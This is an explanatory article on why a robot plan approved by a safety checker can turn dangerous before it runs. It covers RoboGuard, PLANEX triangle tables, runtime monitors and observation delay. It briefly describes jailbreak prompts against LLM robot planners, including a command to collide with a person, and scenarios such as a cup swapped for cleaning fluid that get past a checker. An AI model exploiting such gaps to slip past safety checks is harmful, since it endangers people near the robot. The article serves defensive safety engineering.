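# Scene changes between checking a robot's plan and carrying it out

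## Why a checked robot plan can be wrong by the time it runs

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language usually turn them into a plan before they move. The plan is a short list of steps, such as going somewhere, grasping an object or putting one down. The software that writes the plan makes mistakes, and people can trick it into writing harmful plans. Many designs therefore add a plan checker, a program that compares each plan with safety rules and a stored description of the robot's surroundings, then accepts or rejects it. The checker approves a plan for the surroundings as described. By the time the robot acts, a person may have walked in, or somebody may have moved or swapped an object, and the approved plan may have become dangerous. Computer scientists call the interval between checking a fact and acting on it, when the fact can change, the time-of-check to time-of-use gap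 ("the gap" for short).

### From a command to a movement

Suppose a person at a table asks a home robot for a cup of water. The robot has to fetch the cup from the kitchen counter and carry it along a corridor to the table, and the errand takes 60 seconds.

Mapping software combines camera images and depth-sensor distances into a world model, the robot's stored description of its surroundings, such as a map with objects and people on it. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) store this model as a graph. Its nodes are regions the robot can cross and objects it has detected, including people. Its edges record which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object from.

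A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, then receives the command and the world model and writes the plan. The plan for the cup has four steps: go to counter, pick up cup, go to table, put cup down. Language models can also direct a robot by choosing among learned skills, writing control code or directing a lower-level policy, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated household-robot competition. That entry handed 14 tasks to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a language model released in September 2026.

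The plan checker comes next, before the robot moves. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a common arrangement called propose-and-check, in which a structured model of the environment executes the plan symbolically, and steps that cannot work go back to the language model for another attempt. Whatever passes goes to the executor, the software that turns each step into motion.

Sometimes the executor is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that recent models of this type for robot arms normally output an action chunk, a short series of movements produced at once from a single observation. A chunk is itself a small plan, and it can go out of date in the same way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on moving objects in two simulated benchmarks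 in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, and chunks covering about one second of motion worked best. With longer chunks, the robot kept executing movements computed for the object's earlier position.

### What the check establishes

The state of the world model at the moment of the check is the snapshot. Everything else the checker works with is prediction. In the classical form of symbolic planning, which Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, sets out, a state s is the set of facts that currently hold. Each action A has a list of facts it requires, a list it adds and a list it deletes, and the predicted state after the action is

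s′ = (s \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A),

that is, the old facts without the deleted ones and with the added ones. Picking up the cup requires that the cup is on the counter and the gripper is empty. The action deletes both facts and adds that the robot is holding the cup. A fact on neither list keeps its value, and a fact missing from the state counts as false. "A person is in the corridor" is missing from the snapshot and none of the four steps adds it, so it stays false to the end of the predicted errand. The calculation has no place for a change that the robot did not make.

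Safety rules often cover what happens during an errand as well as how it ends. Many checkers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter the corridor while a person is in it". Linear temporal logic, a common variety, adds operators to "and", "or" and "not". X means in the next state, F means in this state or some later one, G means in every state from now on, and U means that one condition holds until another does. With r for "the robot is in the corridor" and p for "a person is in the corridor", the rule is G ¬(r ∧ p). The checker evaluates it on the predicted states, finds p false in all of them, and accepts the plan. The formula represents time only as the order of states. As Quartey points out, these operators do not by themselves specify durations in seconds, so the formula cannot distinguish a corridor crossing half a second after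 the snapshot from one ten minutes after it.

The reasoning behind a checked plan is sound, but its conclusion is conditional. According to Quartey, such a plan is correct relative to its specification, the link between its symbols and real things, and its model of what actions do. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that their checker, RoboGuard, always returns a plan that obeys the rules it has generated, but they state that it requires an accurate world model. Against prompts designed to get round the language model's safety training, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a command as safe if neither the initial state nor any later state in the sequence is hazardous. It adds that commands which appear safe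 at the outset can still lead to unsafe states during execution if nothing monitors the constraints continuously.

In the errand, the snapshot is at second 0. The robot grasps the cup at second 15, enters the corridor at second 30 and puts the cup down at second 60. In one case, a child enters the corridor at second 20 and stays there. In another, someone tidying the kitchen at second 10 takes the cup of water away and leaves an identical cup of clear cleaning fluid. In both cases, the plan has the same four steps and its acceptance still stands. Obstacle avoidance may keep the robot from hitting the child, but the rule forbade entering the corridor at all, and obstacle avoidance does nothing about the cleaning fluid. The gap between the snapshot and the moment a fact matters also varies. It is 15 seconds for which cup is on the counter and 30 seconds for the state of the corridor.

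### The same fault in operating systems

Programmers met this problem decades before robot builders did. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) examined programs in which the object a name refers to changes between uses. They placed the flaw in a wider class that two studies of operating-system security had described in the 1970s.

A standard example is a Unix program that runs with the administrator's rights on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data in one of that user's files, say /tmp/X. The program first confirms that the user may write to /tmp/X, then opens the file and writes the data. Between the check and the opening, an attacker deletes /tmp/X and creates a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program then writes the data to the password file, which the user had no right to alter.

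Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable flaw: time must pass between the check and the use, and an attacker must be able to make the program's assumptions false during that time. For a robot, these assumptions are the facts about the scene that must stay true for the check's result to remain valid. Any plan that a checker accepts before the robot moves meets the first condition. In a home, almost anyone can meet the second by changing one of those facts.

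They also distinguish a change in what a name refers to from a change in the object itself. Swapping the cups changes which cup "the cup on the counter" refers to, whereas pouring cleaning fluid into the original cup would change the object. A Unix program can guard against redirected names by opening a file once and then using a file descriptor, a reference bound directly to that file, which another program cannot point elsewhere. A robot's grip works a little like a file descriptor, since nobody can swap the cup after second 15 without taking it out of the gripper. But the robot grips the cup after the check, so it secures whichever cup is there at that point.

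*Mind the Gap* (2025) later described the same fault in language-model agents that call software tools, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) described it in agents that operate a web browser.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can often close the gap between a check and the action that depends on it by locking a file so that only one program can use it until that program finishes, or by running the check and the write as one indivisible operation. A robot's surroundings, such as a kitchen, can't be locked this way. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) explains why by looking at which component owns a fact. In the paper's factory example, a language-model planner decides to restart a stopped conveyor. The decision takes about a second to compute, and the command may then wait for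 an operator to confirm it. In the meantime, the operator may pause the line to clear a jam. The paper's model shows that any check on a copy of the state leaves an unprotected interval, which disappears only if the component that owns the state makes the check. A machine controller can own the fact that a conveyor is paused, but no component owns the fact that a corridor is empty. The robot's world model is only a copy of the room's state, so checking it always leaves an unprotected interval.

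Change in a room is also continuous. A file's permissions change from one value to another when a command runs, and a version number can record the switch. A child walking to the corridor passes through every position in between, and "the corridor is empty" remains true until she crosses the threshold, even though she may be inside half a second later. Checking a yes-or-no fact later therefore helps less than the file example would suggest, unless the checker also accounts for where people are heading.

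A robot cannot suspend the people around it or limit what they touch, as an operating system can with a program. Bishop and Dilger could also divide users into trusted and untrusted and work out which of them could redirect a file name, but a household has no such permissions to inspect. Most people there mean no harm, and they react to the robot. The child, for example, may step aside for it or run towards it.

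A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than software errors. Administrators can usually restore a damaged file from a backup, and some programmers skip the check, attempt the operation and handle any error that results. A robot can back out of a corridor, though this takes time, but it cannot undo the harm if someone swallows cleaning fluid it served them. If it stops suddenly while carrying a full cup, it may spill water on the floor in front of the child.

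### Changed scenes and misread scenes

A plan can also fail because the snapshot was wrong from the start. If the child was already in the corridor at second 0 and the person detector missed her, the gap did not cause the failure. A new camera image corrects an outdated fact, but a detector that missed the child once may well miss her again, so this error needs a different repair. Quartey warns that failing to detect an object is no evidence of its absence, even though symbolic planners conventionally treat missing facts as false. Wrong detections were the main source of error in the part of his system that locates the objects an instruction mentions.

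A mistaken fact counts as a scene change, rather than a wrong reading, if it was true when the sensor took the reading. The sensor may have taken that reading well before the check. If the robot's cameras last covered the corridor five minutes before the snapshot, a child could have entered in those five minutes and still be missing from the map. This is a scene change even though it happened before the check, because the reading was correct when taken. The quantity to watch is therefore observation age, the time since the sensor took the reading behind a decision.

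The cleaning fluid example belongs in both categories because the swap happened after the check, and a camera that cannot distinguish the fluid from water would not detect the swap even if it checked the counter again.

### Kinds of change

In an arrival, something enters the scene that was not in the snapshot, like the child in the corridor. This is a problem for checkers that derive their rules from the map, because a rule about a person may not exist until a person appears on the map. In a physical test of RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find somebody and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard generated a rule and kept the robot away. This worked because RoboGuard stayed in the control loop and received each map update, whereas a checker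 that ran only at the start would have had no rule to apply.

If someone pushes the cup to the back of the counter or pulls a chair into the corridor, the robot's list of objects is still correct, but a recorded position is wrong. A symbolic check can miss this because, as Quartey notes, physically different scenes can share one symbolic description. The cup is still "on the counter" after the push, so the symbolic check would pass again, but an arm motion computed for the old position would miss the cup.

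Substitution is harder to detect. The new cup looks the same as the old one and is in the same place, so a program that compares the current map with the snapshot finds no difference, even though the cup is a different object with different contents.

The robot also changes the scene itself, even when nobody else is at home. Quartey gives a simulated example in which a robot fetches a ball from under a garden table and leaves it beside a conifer. A later instruction asks the robot to put the same ball on the table. If the planner still uses the original map, it sends the robot back to look under the table. Intended effects, such as moving the ball, are predictable because the action's lists of added and deleted facts include them, but those lists don't include accidents such as water spilled on the corridor floor.

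### Ways of dealing with the gap

A re-check repeats some or all of the check at a set point during execution, using fresh observations, for instance just before the robot enters the corridor. A runtime monitor is a program that keeps testing a condition while the robot acts and intervenes when the condition fails. The most demanding approach verifies the plan in advance against every change that could happen within stated limits, so that the robot always has a safe fallback. The fallback is what the robot does when it may no longer continue its plan, such as stopping, retreating or putting its load down. Each of these approaches can cause a false stop, an interruption when the plan was still safe.

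## Listing the facts a plan check relies on

Re-checks and runtime monitors both need a list of facts to watch. A robot cannot look again at everything in its world model before each movement, and most of it does not affect the errand. A useful list contains the facts that the plan check assumed, and a builder can work out most of them from the plan before the robot moves.

A plan check proves that the plan obeys the rules if the world starts in the snapshot state and then changes only as the action model predicts. Once the room departs from the snapshot or the model, the proof may no longer apply. The proof fails if a child enters the corridor. If a cushion falls off the sofa, the plan stays safe because the cushion's position is not one of the assumptions, which are the facts used in the proof.

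The verdict also depends on the rules being correct. Some checkers generate their rules from the snapshot, so those rules can go out of date along with the facts.

### How RoboGuard writes rules for a scene

RoboGuard, the plan checker from Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from general rules that a designer writes in ordinary language before the robot goes into service. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The designer also describes the actions the robot can perform.

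While the robot works, a language model separate from the planner receives these rules and the current map as text. The user's command never reaches this model, so a malicious prompt cannot directly influence the formulas it writes. The model works through the general rules one at a time, writing temporal-logic formulas about the actions the robot could take in the mapped scene. If the map has two regions and the robot can only travel, the possible actions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If a person is standing in region 1, the model can write G ¬goto(region_1), meaning that the robot must never go to region 1. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" into a single formula, φ_safe.

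RoboGuard then converts φ_safe into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, some of which are accepting. The automaton reads the proposed plan one action at a time and changes state according to each action. If it ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies φ_safe and goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard rejects the plan and returns φ_safe in its place.

The theorem that Ravichandran and colleagues prove about RoboGuard guarantees only that the result is safe as judged by the formula φ_safe. It does not establish that the formula is right, and they acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formula matches the designer's understanding of safety in that setting. RoboGuard's failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In some tests, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed the step-by-step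 reasoning that preceded each formula, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the theorem applies equally to both versions.

RoboGuard's main result measures how often malicious prompts led to harmful behaviour, so it doesn't show how often an approved plan becomes unsafe because somebody later changes the scene. The researchers did add and remove regions and objects in simulation, but they did this to test the attacks on a variety of maps.

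### Expired facts and expired rules

In one physical test, RoboGuard had no rule about people until the robot found someone. This test is more informative about scene changes because it shows that a change in the world model can make the rules out of date as well as the facts.

The robot in this test found a person while exploring, so the test shows an incomplete map being filled in rather than someone arriving. An arrival would affect the rules in the same way, because RoboGuard generates them from whatever the map contains. In both cases the new rule depends on the mapping software detecting the person, which is why the requirement for an accurate world model is so important. If the software misses the child, RoboGuard will have no rule that protects her, however often it regenerates its rules.

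Suppose a checker of this kind writes its formulas for the cup errand at second 0, when the corridor is empty. The child enters at second 20. A new camera image shows her at second 29, just before the robot reaches the corridor, and the checker runs the plan through the same automaton again. The plan still passes because no formula restricts the corridor.

A designer can hand-write a rule such as G ¬(r ∧ p), which forbids the robot to be in the corridor (r) while a person is there (p), before any person appears on the map. When the new image makes p true, the same re-check rejects the plan. Fresh observations are enough to correct the verdict because only a fact was out of date. With the generated formulas, the rules are out of date too, so the checker must write new ones from the new map before it examines the plan again.

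Generated rules can also stay in force after the reason for them is gone. If the person in region 1 walks to region 2, the rule G ¬goto(region_1) causes a false stop by keeping the robot out of an empty region, and nothing keeps the robot out of region 2. RoboGuard requires the language model to give a reason beside each formula, but the automaton uses only the formula, which mentions the region and not the person. A builder could store the reason, such as "a person is in region 1", as an assumption of the rule and rewrite the rule when that assumption fails.

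RoboGuard handles both problems by regenerating its rules as the map changes. Each regeneration takes one language-model query of about 4,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Ravichandran and colleagues consider light enough for the robot's control loop. The general rules, such as the one against harming people, stay the same.

### Plans built on an old map

A rule can also become outdated when a planner turns it into a shape on a map. LIMP, a system by Quartey and colleagues, converts spoken-style instructions into temporal logic and then into robot movements. In one demonstration, the robot had to carry a green plush toy to a whiteboard while avoiding another robot in front of the toy. LIMP looked for all three in images the robot had captured earlier while mapping the space. It then marked the area near the other robot as an obstacle and planned a path around that area.

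That area represents the avoidance rule geometrically, and its position comes from the old images. If the other robot has since driven away, the marked area stays where it was, and the new path may lead to the robot's current position. Quartey states that the method assumes the mapped environment remains static. On 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with requirements about order or avoidance, 79% of LIMP's plans met every requirement, compared with 38% for each of two other systems. Because the method assumes that the map stays valid, these figures measure how well LIMP understood the instructions.

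REALM, a later system in the same dissertation, handles changes the robot itself makes, such as moving the ball from under the garden table to the conifer. It stores the scene as many small, soft-edged, coloured 3D blobs and records which blobs belong to which object. When a plan moves the ball, REALM predicts where the ball's blobs will end up and creates a new revision of the scene. In the garden study, its predictions moved the same 254 blobs for both instructions and left all the others unchanged. For the next instruction, REALM recomputes the object locations, obstacles and plan from the latest revision.

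REALM also attaches a digest, a short code computed from the data, to the products it derives from each revision. This prevents a plan from combining an object's location from one revision with obstacles from another. A plan checker could likewise store an identifier for the snapshot with every verdict. If the identifier no longer matched the current world model, the robot could detect that something had changed since the check.

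The evidence for REALM comes from simulated robot plans and AI-generated images of the scene afterwards. As Quartey points out, accepting a new revision does not establish that the robot physically achieved the predicted result. The prediction also leaves out anything other people do, so if someone puts the ball in a shed, REALM needs real camera images to detect the change.

### Working backwards from the goal

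If the robot stops whenever the snapshot identifier doesn't match, it will stop for a fallen cushion as well as for a child in the corridor. To stop only for changes that affect its plan, the robot needs to know which facts the rest of the plan uses. A method for finding these facts comes from Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe how one program, STRIPS, wrote Shakey's plans and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. Shakey worked in an area with seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, which it could push.

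Fikes and colleagues observed that many execution problems would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but they thought this would take too long. Their system took between 3 and 14 minutes on the four test problems it could solve without reusing earlier plans. PLANEX instead checked whether the rest of the existing plan could still succeed.

The calculation runs backwards. Let N be the set of facts that must hold after an action A. The facts that must hold before it are

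N′ = (N \ Add(A)) ∪ Pre(A),

where Add(A) contains the facts that the action makes true and Pre(A) contains those it requires. In words, remove what the action will provide and add what it needs. The formula applies only if the action does not delete anything in N. Planning researchers call this regression.

The goal of the errand is to have the cup on the table. Putting the cup down achieves this if the robot is at the table, is holding the cup and has free space for it. One step earlier, going to the table gets the robot there if the corridor is passable. So before the robot leaves the counter, the rest of the plan relies on the robot holding the cup, the corridor being passable and the table having free space, but no longer on the cup being on the counter.

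Fikes and colleagues stored the results in what they called a triangle table. The version below covers the errand and includes only the facts the plan uses.

| Next step | Facts from the snapshot | Provided by going to counter | Provided by picking up cup | Provided by going to table | Provided by putting cup down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to counter | Way to counter is clear | | | | |
| 2. Pick up cup | Cup is on counter; gripper is empty | Robot is at counter | | | |
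| 3. Go to table | Corridor is passable | | | | |
| 4. Put cup down | Table has free space | | Robot is holding cup | Robot is at table | |
| Goal reached | | | | | Cup is on table |

The facts the plan needs from step 3 onwards are in the row for step 3 and all the rows below it, within the snapshot column and the columns for steps 1 and 2, which the robot has already carried out. These are the same three facts as before. Fikes and colleagues call each such rectangle of cells a kernel. At the start of the plan, the kernel is the snapshot column, so that column lists everything the whole plan requires of the initial scene.

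Before each action, PLANEX tested the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and continued from the latest point whose facts all held. If someone else carries the cup to the table at second 10, the goal's kernel is true and the robot can stop. If the gripper slips and leaves the cup on the counter, the robot goes back to step 2. If the cup falls on the corridor floor, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described a first version that carried out only the part of the plan still needed for the task.

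In one experiment, the physical robot was travelling through a second room to a third when it detected a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX sent it through a fourth room instead, without requesting a new plan. It could do this because its plan was generalised, with variables replacing particular doors, rooms and boxes wherever the logic allowed.

This flexibility has a drawback for the errand. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that has to push a box under a window and finds another box already there. PLANEX accepts the other box, since it serves the same purpose. An executor that treated cups this way would accept the identical cup of cleaning fluid. The entry "cup is on counter" is too general, so the list should specify the cup the robot saw in the snapshot.

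The technique has lasted. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) still considered the reasons for it relevant and proposed an extended version as a general programming language for robots. A blog post that borrows the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, promotes research for the AAAI 2026 conference that uses regression to help learn planning policies. The post claims that these policies beat the state of the art.

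### Adding the facts that safety rules need

The triangle table lists what must be true for the robot to reach its goal. A child standing at the side of the corridor may leave it passable, so every entry in the triangle table can remain true while the robot breaks the safety rule. A builder therefore has to list the facts that the rules depend on as well as those the goal depends on. For the rule G ¬(r ∧ p), the plan makes r true while the robot travels to the table, so p must be false during that time. This adds "no person is in corridor" to the list.

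With the timings from the errand, the full list looks like this:

| Fact | Why it is on the list | When the robot can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Way to counter is clear | Step 1 requires it | On reaching the counter, by second 15 |
| This cup is on counter | Step 2 requires it | Once the robot has grasped it, at second 15 |
| Gripper is empty | Step 2 requires it | Once the robot has grasped the cup, at second 15 |
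| Corridor is passable | Step 3 requires it | On leaving the corridor, some time after second 30 |
| No person is in corridor | The safety rule requires it | On leaving the corridor, some time after second 30 |
| Robot is holding cup | Step 2 provides it and step 4 requires it | Once the cup is on the table, at second 60 |
| Table has free space | Step 4 requires it | Once the cup is on the table, at second 60 |

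Removing facts from the list once the plan no longer relies on them prevents false stops. After second 15, somebody can put another cup on the counter or clear the counter without affecting the plan. A program that kept comparing the whole scene with the snapshot would stop the robot unnecessarily. If the robot has to return to an earlier step, the facts for that step go back on the list. For example, if it drops the cup on the counter, the list must again include the cup's location.

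Safety rules can have an end point too. Quartey notes that observing safe behaviour so far cannot establish G ¬b, which requires avoiding b forever. If the rule only needs to apply until the robot reaches its goal g, a designer can instead write (¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b), which says that the robot must eventually reach g and that b must stay false up to and including that moment. For the corridor, b means that the robot and a person are there together. Once the plan has taken the robot out of the corridor for good, b stays false wherever people go, so the robot can stop watching for people there.

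The table also shows that some facts must hold for a period of time. PLANEX tested its kernels between actions, which works for "gripper is empty" because the robot needs that fact at the moment it grasps the cup. But "no person is in corridor" must stay true for the whole crossing. A test at the corridor entrance covers only the first instant, so a runtime monitor has to evaluate the temporal-logic rule as the robot moves.

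Facts that an earlier step should have made true also need confirmation. The action model predicts that the robot will be holding the cup after step 2, but Quartey warns that a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that it is. A grasping skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. If the executor just marks step 2 as complete, "robot is holding cup" enters the world model as an untested prediction. A camera image or a force reading from the gripper can supply the missing evidence.

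Builders also have to list facts that an action depends on but the plan leaves out. In RoboGuard's published interface, the robot's travel function takes a destination and finds the most efficient route to it. The plan for the errand would therefore contain goto(table) but not mention the corridor. A generated rule G ¬goto(corridor) would not by itself reject this plan, even if the route ran through the corridor. To put the corridor on the list, the builder has to write each region on the route as a separate step or get the route from the navigation software before the check.

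### Hazards that nobody listed

Working backwards finds only the facts that appear in a goal, an action description or a rule. In the errand, no action requires the cup to contain water, so the robot can pick up a cup of cleaning fluid, carry it through an empty corridor and put it on the table while every entry on the list remains true. Even the more specific entry "this cup is on counter" would not help if somebody replaced the water in the original cup with cleaning fluid.

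Fikes and colleagues considered how a robot might correct an incomplete action description from experience. If an action repeatedly fails to produce a predicted effect, the system could restrict the action's preconditions to those that guarantee the effect. They offered no algorithm for this. Even with one, the robot would learn only from failures it could observe. It would record serving cleaning fluid as a success, because doing so produces all the effects in the action model.

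Language models offer another way to find missing assumptions, because they can suggest hazards that nobody wrote down. RoboGuard, for example, uses one to turn "do not harm anyone" into formulas about particular objects and places. The hammer example shows that the model can miss a hazard, and it can only use what is on the map. If the map contains a node called "cup" but doesn't describe the liquid inside it, the model is unlikely to write a rule about cleaning fluid.

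Some verifiers use a language model to judge a plan before it runs in a simulator or on a robot. The model translates the instruction into temporal logic, then reviews the sequence of actions for gaps and inconsistencies. This can catch a plan that puts the cup down without first picking it up, which would be a mistake even if the room stayed the same. But the sequence is the same whether or not the child is in the corridor, so approving it does not identify which facts to watch afterwards. Verifying each segment of the plan during execution would allow later judgements to use newer information, but the robot would still need to know what to look for.

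For the errand, a designer who thinks of the problem can add "this cup contains water" to the list by hand. The robot's camera cannot test this fact, which matters until somebody drinks from the cup, after the plan has ended. The designer may then change the plan so that the robot fills an empty cup at the tap and holds it until it reaches the table.

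## Measuring how old the robot's information is when it acts

Every fact on the errand's list comes from a sensor reading taken some time before the robot uses the fact. A builder who knows the length of this delay, called the observation age, can work out how far a person could have walked in that time and how likely it is that somebody came in.

### The parts of the delay

For any fact the plan relies on, the observation age at the moment of use is a sum:

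age = T_sense + T_map + T_plan + T_check + T_wait + T_act

T_sense is the time the camera needs to capture and deliver an image. T_map is the time the mapping software needs to find the objects in the image and update the world model. T_plan and T_check are the times for writing the plan and checking it. T_wait is the time spent in network queues, waiting for an operator's confirmation and carrying out the earlier steps of the plan. T_act is the time the robot has already spent on the current action.

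Whether T_plan counts toward the gap depends on the design. If the checker uses the same map as the planner, T_plan counts, because the map ages while the language model writes the plan and the check starts with old information. If the checker takes a new snapshot after the plan is finished, T_plan drops out of the sum, but T_wait remains. In the errand, T_wait is 30 seconds for the state of the corridor because the robot fetches the cup first.

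*MAESTRO* (2025), a system in which a language model writes programs that call separate robot modules, offers an unusually complete set of timings:

| Part of the sum | What the system was doing | Calls | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_map | Outlining objects in an image | 1,433 | 4.4 s | 0.9 to 24.8 s |
| T_plan | Writing the first plan | 61 | 20.8 s | 9.6 to 40.3 s |
| T_plan | Writing a new plan during the task | 509 | 15.5 s | 5.1 to 77.6 s |
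| T_plan | Computing a path for the arm | 37 | 0.6 s | 0.0 to 0.8 s |
| T_check | Asking a model whether a step succeeded | 151 | 0.25 s | 0.24 to 0.32 s |
| T_act | Running a learned skill | 17 | 48.4 s | 22.1 to 69.8 s |

The check in this table tests for success, not safety, so its timing only suggests how long one short query takes. The ranges matter as much as the means, because a builder who allowed the mean of 15.5 seconds for a new plan would have been a minute short on the slowest call.

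### Language-model planners

Planning time depends heavily on where the model runs. *HiMe* (2026), a memory system for robots, timed whole planner calls, each of which searched the memory and then wrote a plan. With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model accessed over the internet, the median call took 38.6 seconds, and one in a hundred took more than 57 seconds. Two Qwen3-VL models running on local hardware had medians of 6.1 and 6.8 seconds, although the larger one wrote slightly more text than GPT-4o. HiMe's low-level controller does not wait for the planner, so the robot keeps moving during each call, following the previous plan.

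Other systems have similar delays. *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents* (2026) reports 95th-percentile planner call times of 43.6 seconds for one system and 47.0 seconds for another. In both, the planner took up more than 95% of the time in each round, and the robot then made at most 16 small movements before the next call. *AgenticCache* (2026) found that agents in several benchmarks spent over 70% of their running time on planning queries.

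Some of this time is avoidable. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning version planned better on average, but on 44% of tasks the other version did at least as well and took less than 2% as long.

Planning only a moment ahead can be much faster. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates waypoints, target positions for a robot's arms with a duration for each. When the model generated a waypoint one token at a time, planning took 1,094 milliseconds and the full request took 1,266. Each request produced about half a second of motion, so the arms stood still 71% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint in one pass cut planning to 125 milliseconds and the full request to 293.

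Many simulators freeze the scene while the model runs, which hides planning time. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) converted each model's computing time into elapsed time in a simulated emergency, so the emergency developed while the model worked. The change substantially affected how well the agents did. An assessor reading a planner's test results should therefore find out whether the scene kept changing while the planner ran.

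The measured age also depends on where the interval starts and ends. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of GPT-6 Astra and other agents controlling robots directly, measures from the end of the latest observation request to the submission of the next action that the robot executes. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures from when the observation is captured to when the actions arrive in the control queue, including network time. Both intervals end before the robot has finished moving, so neither includes T_act.

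### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model normally responds faster than a planner, but response times vary widely. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. With the released software and no optional speed-ups, one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds.

The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in speed. The slowest model, VLA-0, outputs its movements as 208 numerical tokens, one after another, which accounted for 99% of the time each call took. Models that refine a whole chunk of movements in a few passes were much quicker.

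Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model could supply movements as fast as a simulated robot used them, at 20 per second. Ten of 19 configurations could. A model can pass this test with old information, because the test measures only how fast movements are supplied. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, took 4.4 times as long per call as a model called VLA-Adapter but less time per movement, because it produced 50 movements per call instead of 8.

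### The blind interval inside an action chunk

If a child steps in front of the arm just after the camera takes the image for an action chunk, the robot cannot respond to her until it starts a chunk based on a newer image.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give formulas for the average observation age during execution, which they call staleness. Let H be the number of movements the robot executes from each chunk and L the model's delay, both in control steps. The first movement starts L steps after the image and the last one starts L + H − 1 steps after it, so the average is

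L + (H − 1)/2.

In the main experiments, a control step lasted 50 milliseconds and H was 5. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, L is 2 and the average age is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. The last movement ends 7 steps, or 350 milliseconds, after the image.

These figures are for synchronous execution, in which the robot finishes its movements, takes an image and holds still until the model outputs the next chunk of actions. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Wen and colleagues tested a "lazy" version, which starts the model just early enough to avoid a pause, and a "continuous" version, which restarts the model as soon as it finishes.

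| Execution with a 100 ms delay | Pause per chunk | Average observation age | Age when the last movement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100 ms | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | None | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous | None | 125 ms | 200 ms |

Lazy execution removes the pauses but does not make the robot's information any fresher. Continuous execution does, but it requires running the model much more often.

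On a real robot, a chunk of movements planned from one image can last half a second. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran π0.5 with 20-millisecond steps, and their synchronous version executed 25 movements per chunk. The model took 76 milliseconds to compute each chunk and the local network added another 10 to 20, so the last movement ended about 0.6 seconds after the image was taken.

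### What delay does to success rates

Wen and colleagues took four simulated tabletop tasks that existing models nearly always complete and made the target objects move. When π0.5 had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay reduced its success rate from 71.5% with no delay to 40.5%. When it had to pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, the same delay reduced success only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost stationary, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

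The precision the task required explains much of the contrast. The bowl had to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moved 2 cm in 200 milliseconds. Pauses also hurt performance, because an arm that keeps stopping falls behind a moving target.

Wen and colleagues found that delay affects a robot in roughly the same way as a faster target. The success rate at target speed v is close to the rate that the robot achieves without delay at speed λv, where

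λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in average observation age) + b × (pause steps per movement).

Each model and task has its own fitted values of a and b. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, a was 0.33 and b was 0.32. A synchronous delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the average age from 2 steps to 4 and adds 2 pause steps for every 5 movements, so λ is 1 + 0.33 + 0.13, or about 1.46. With this delay, a plate moving at 0.1 m/s is about as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without it. For π0.5, success rates predicted this way had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 percentage points against the measured rates.

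*RAVEL* (2026) found that old images reduced success on moving objects more than infrequent updates did. It varied the two separately in a simulator that paused during inference. The success rate was 46.89% when images were 2 steps old and the model's view of the scene was updated every 2 steps. It fell to 31.11% with images 8 steps old, and to 38.22% with images still 2 steps old but updates every 8 steps.

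A physical arm showed the same pattern, though with only five attempts per setting. Wen and colleagues had it try to pick up a small bag that a motor pulled along at 0.02 m/s. Raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced the successes from three to none. When nothing moved, the arm succeeded every time at every delay.

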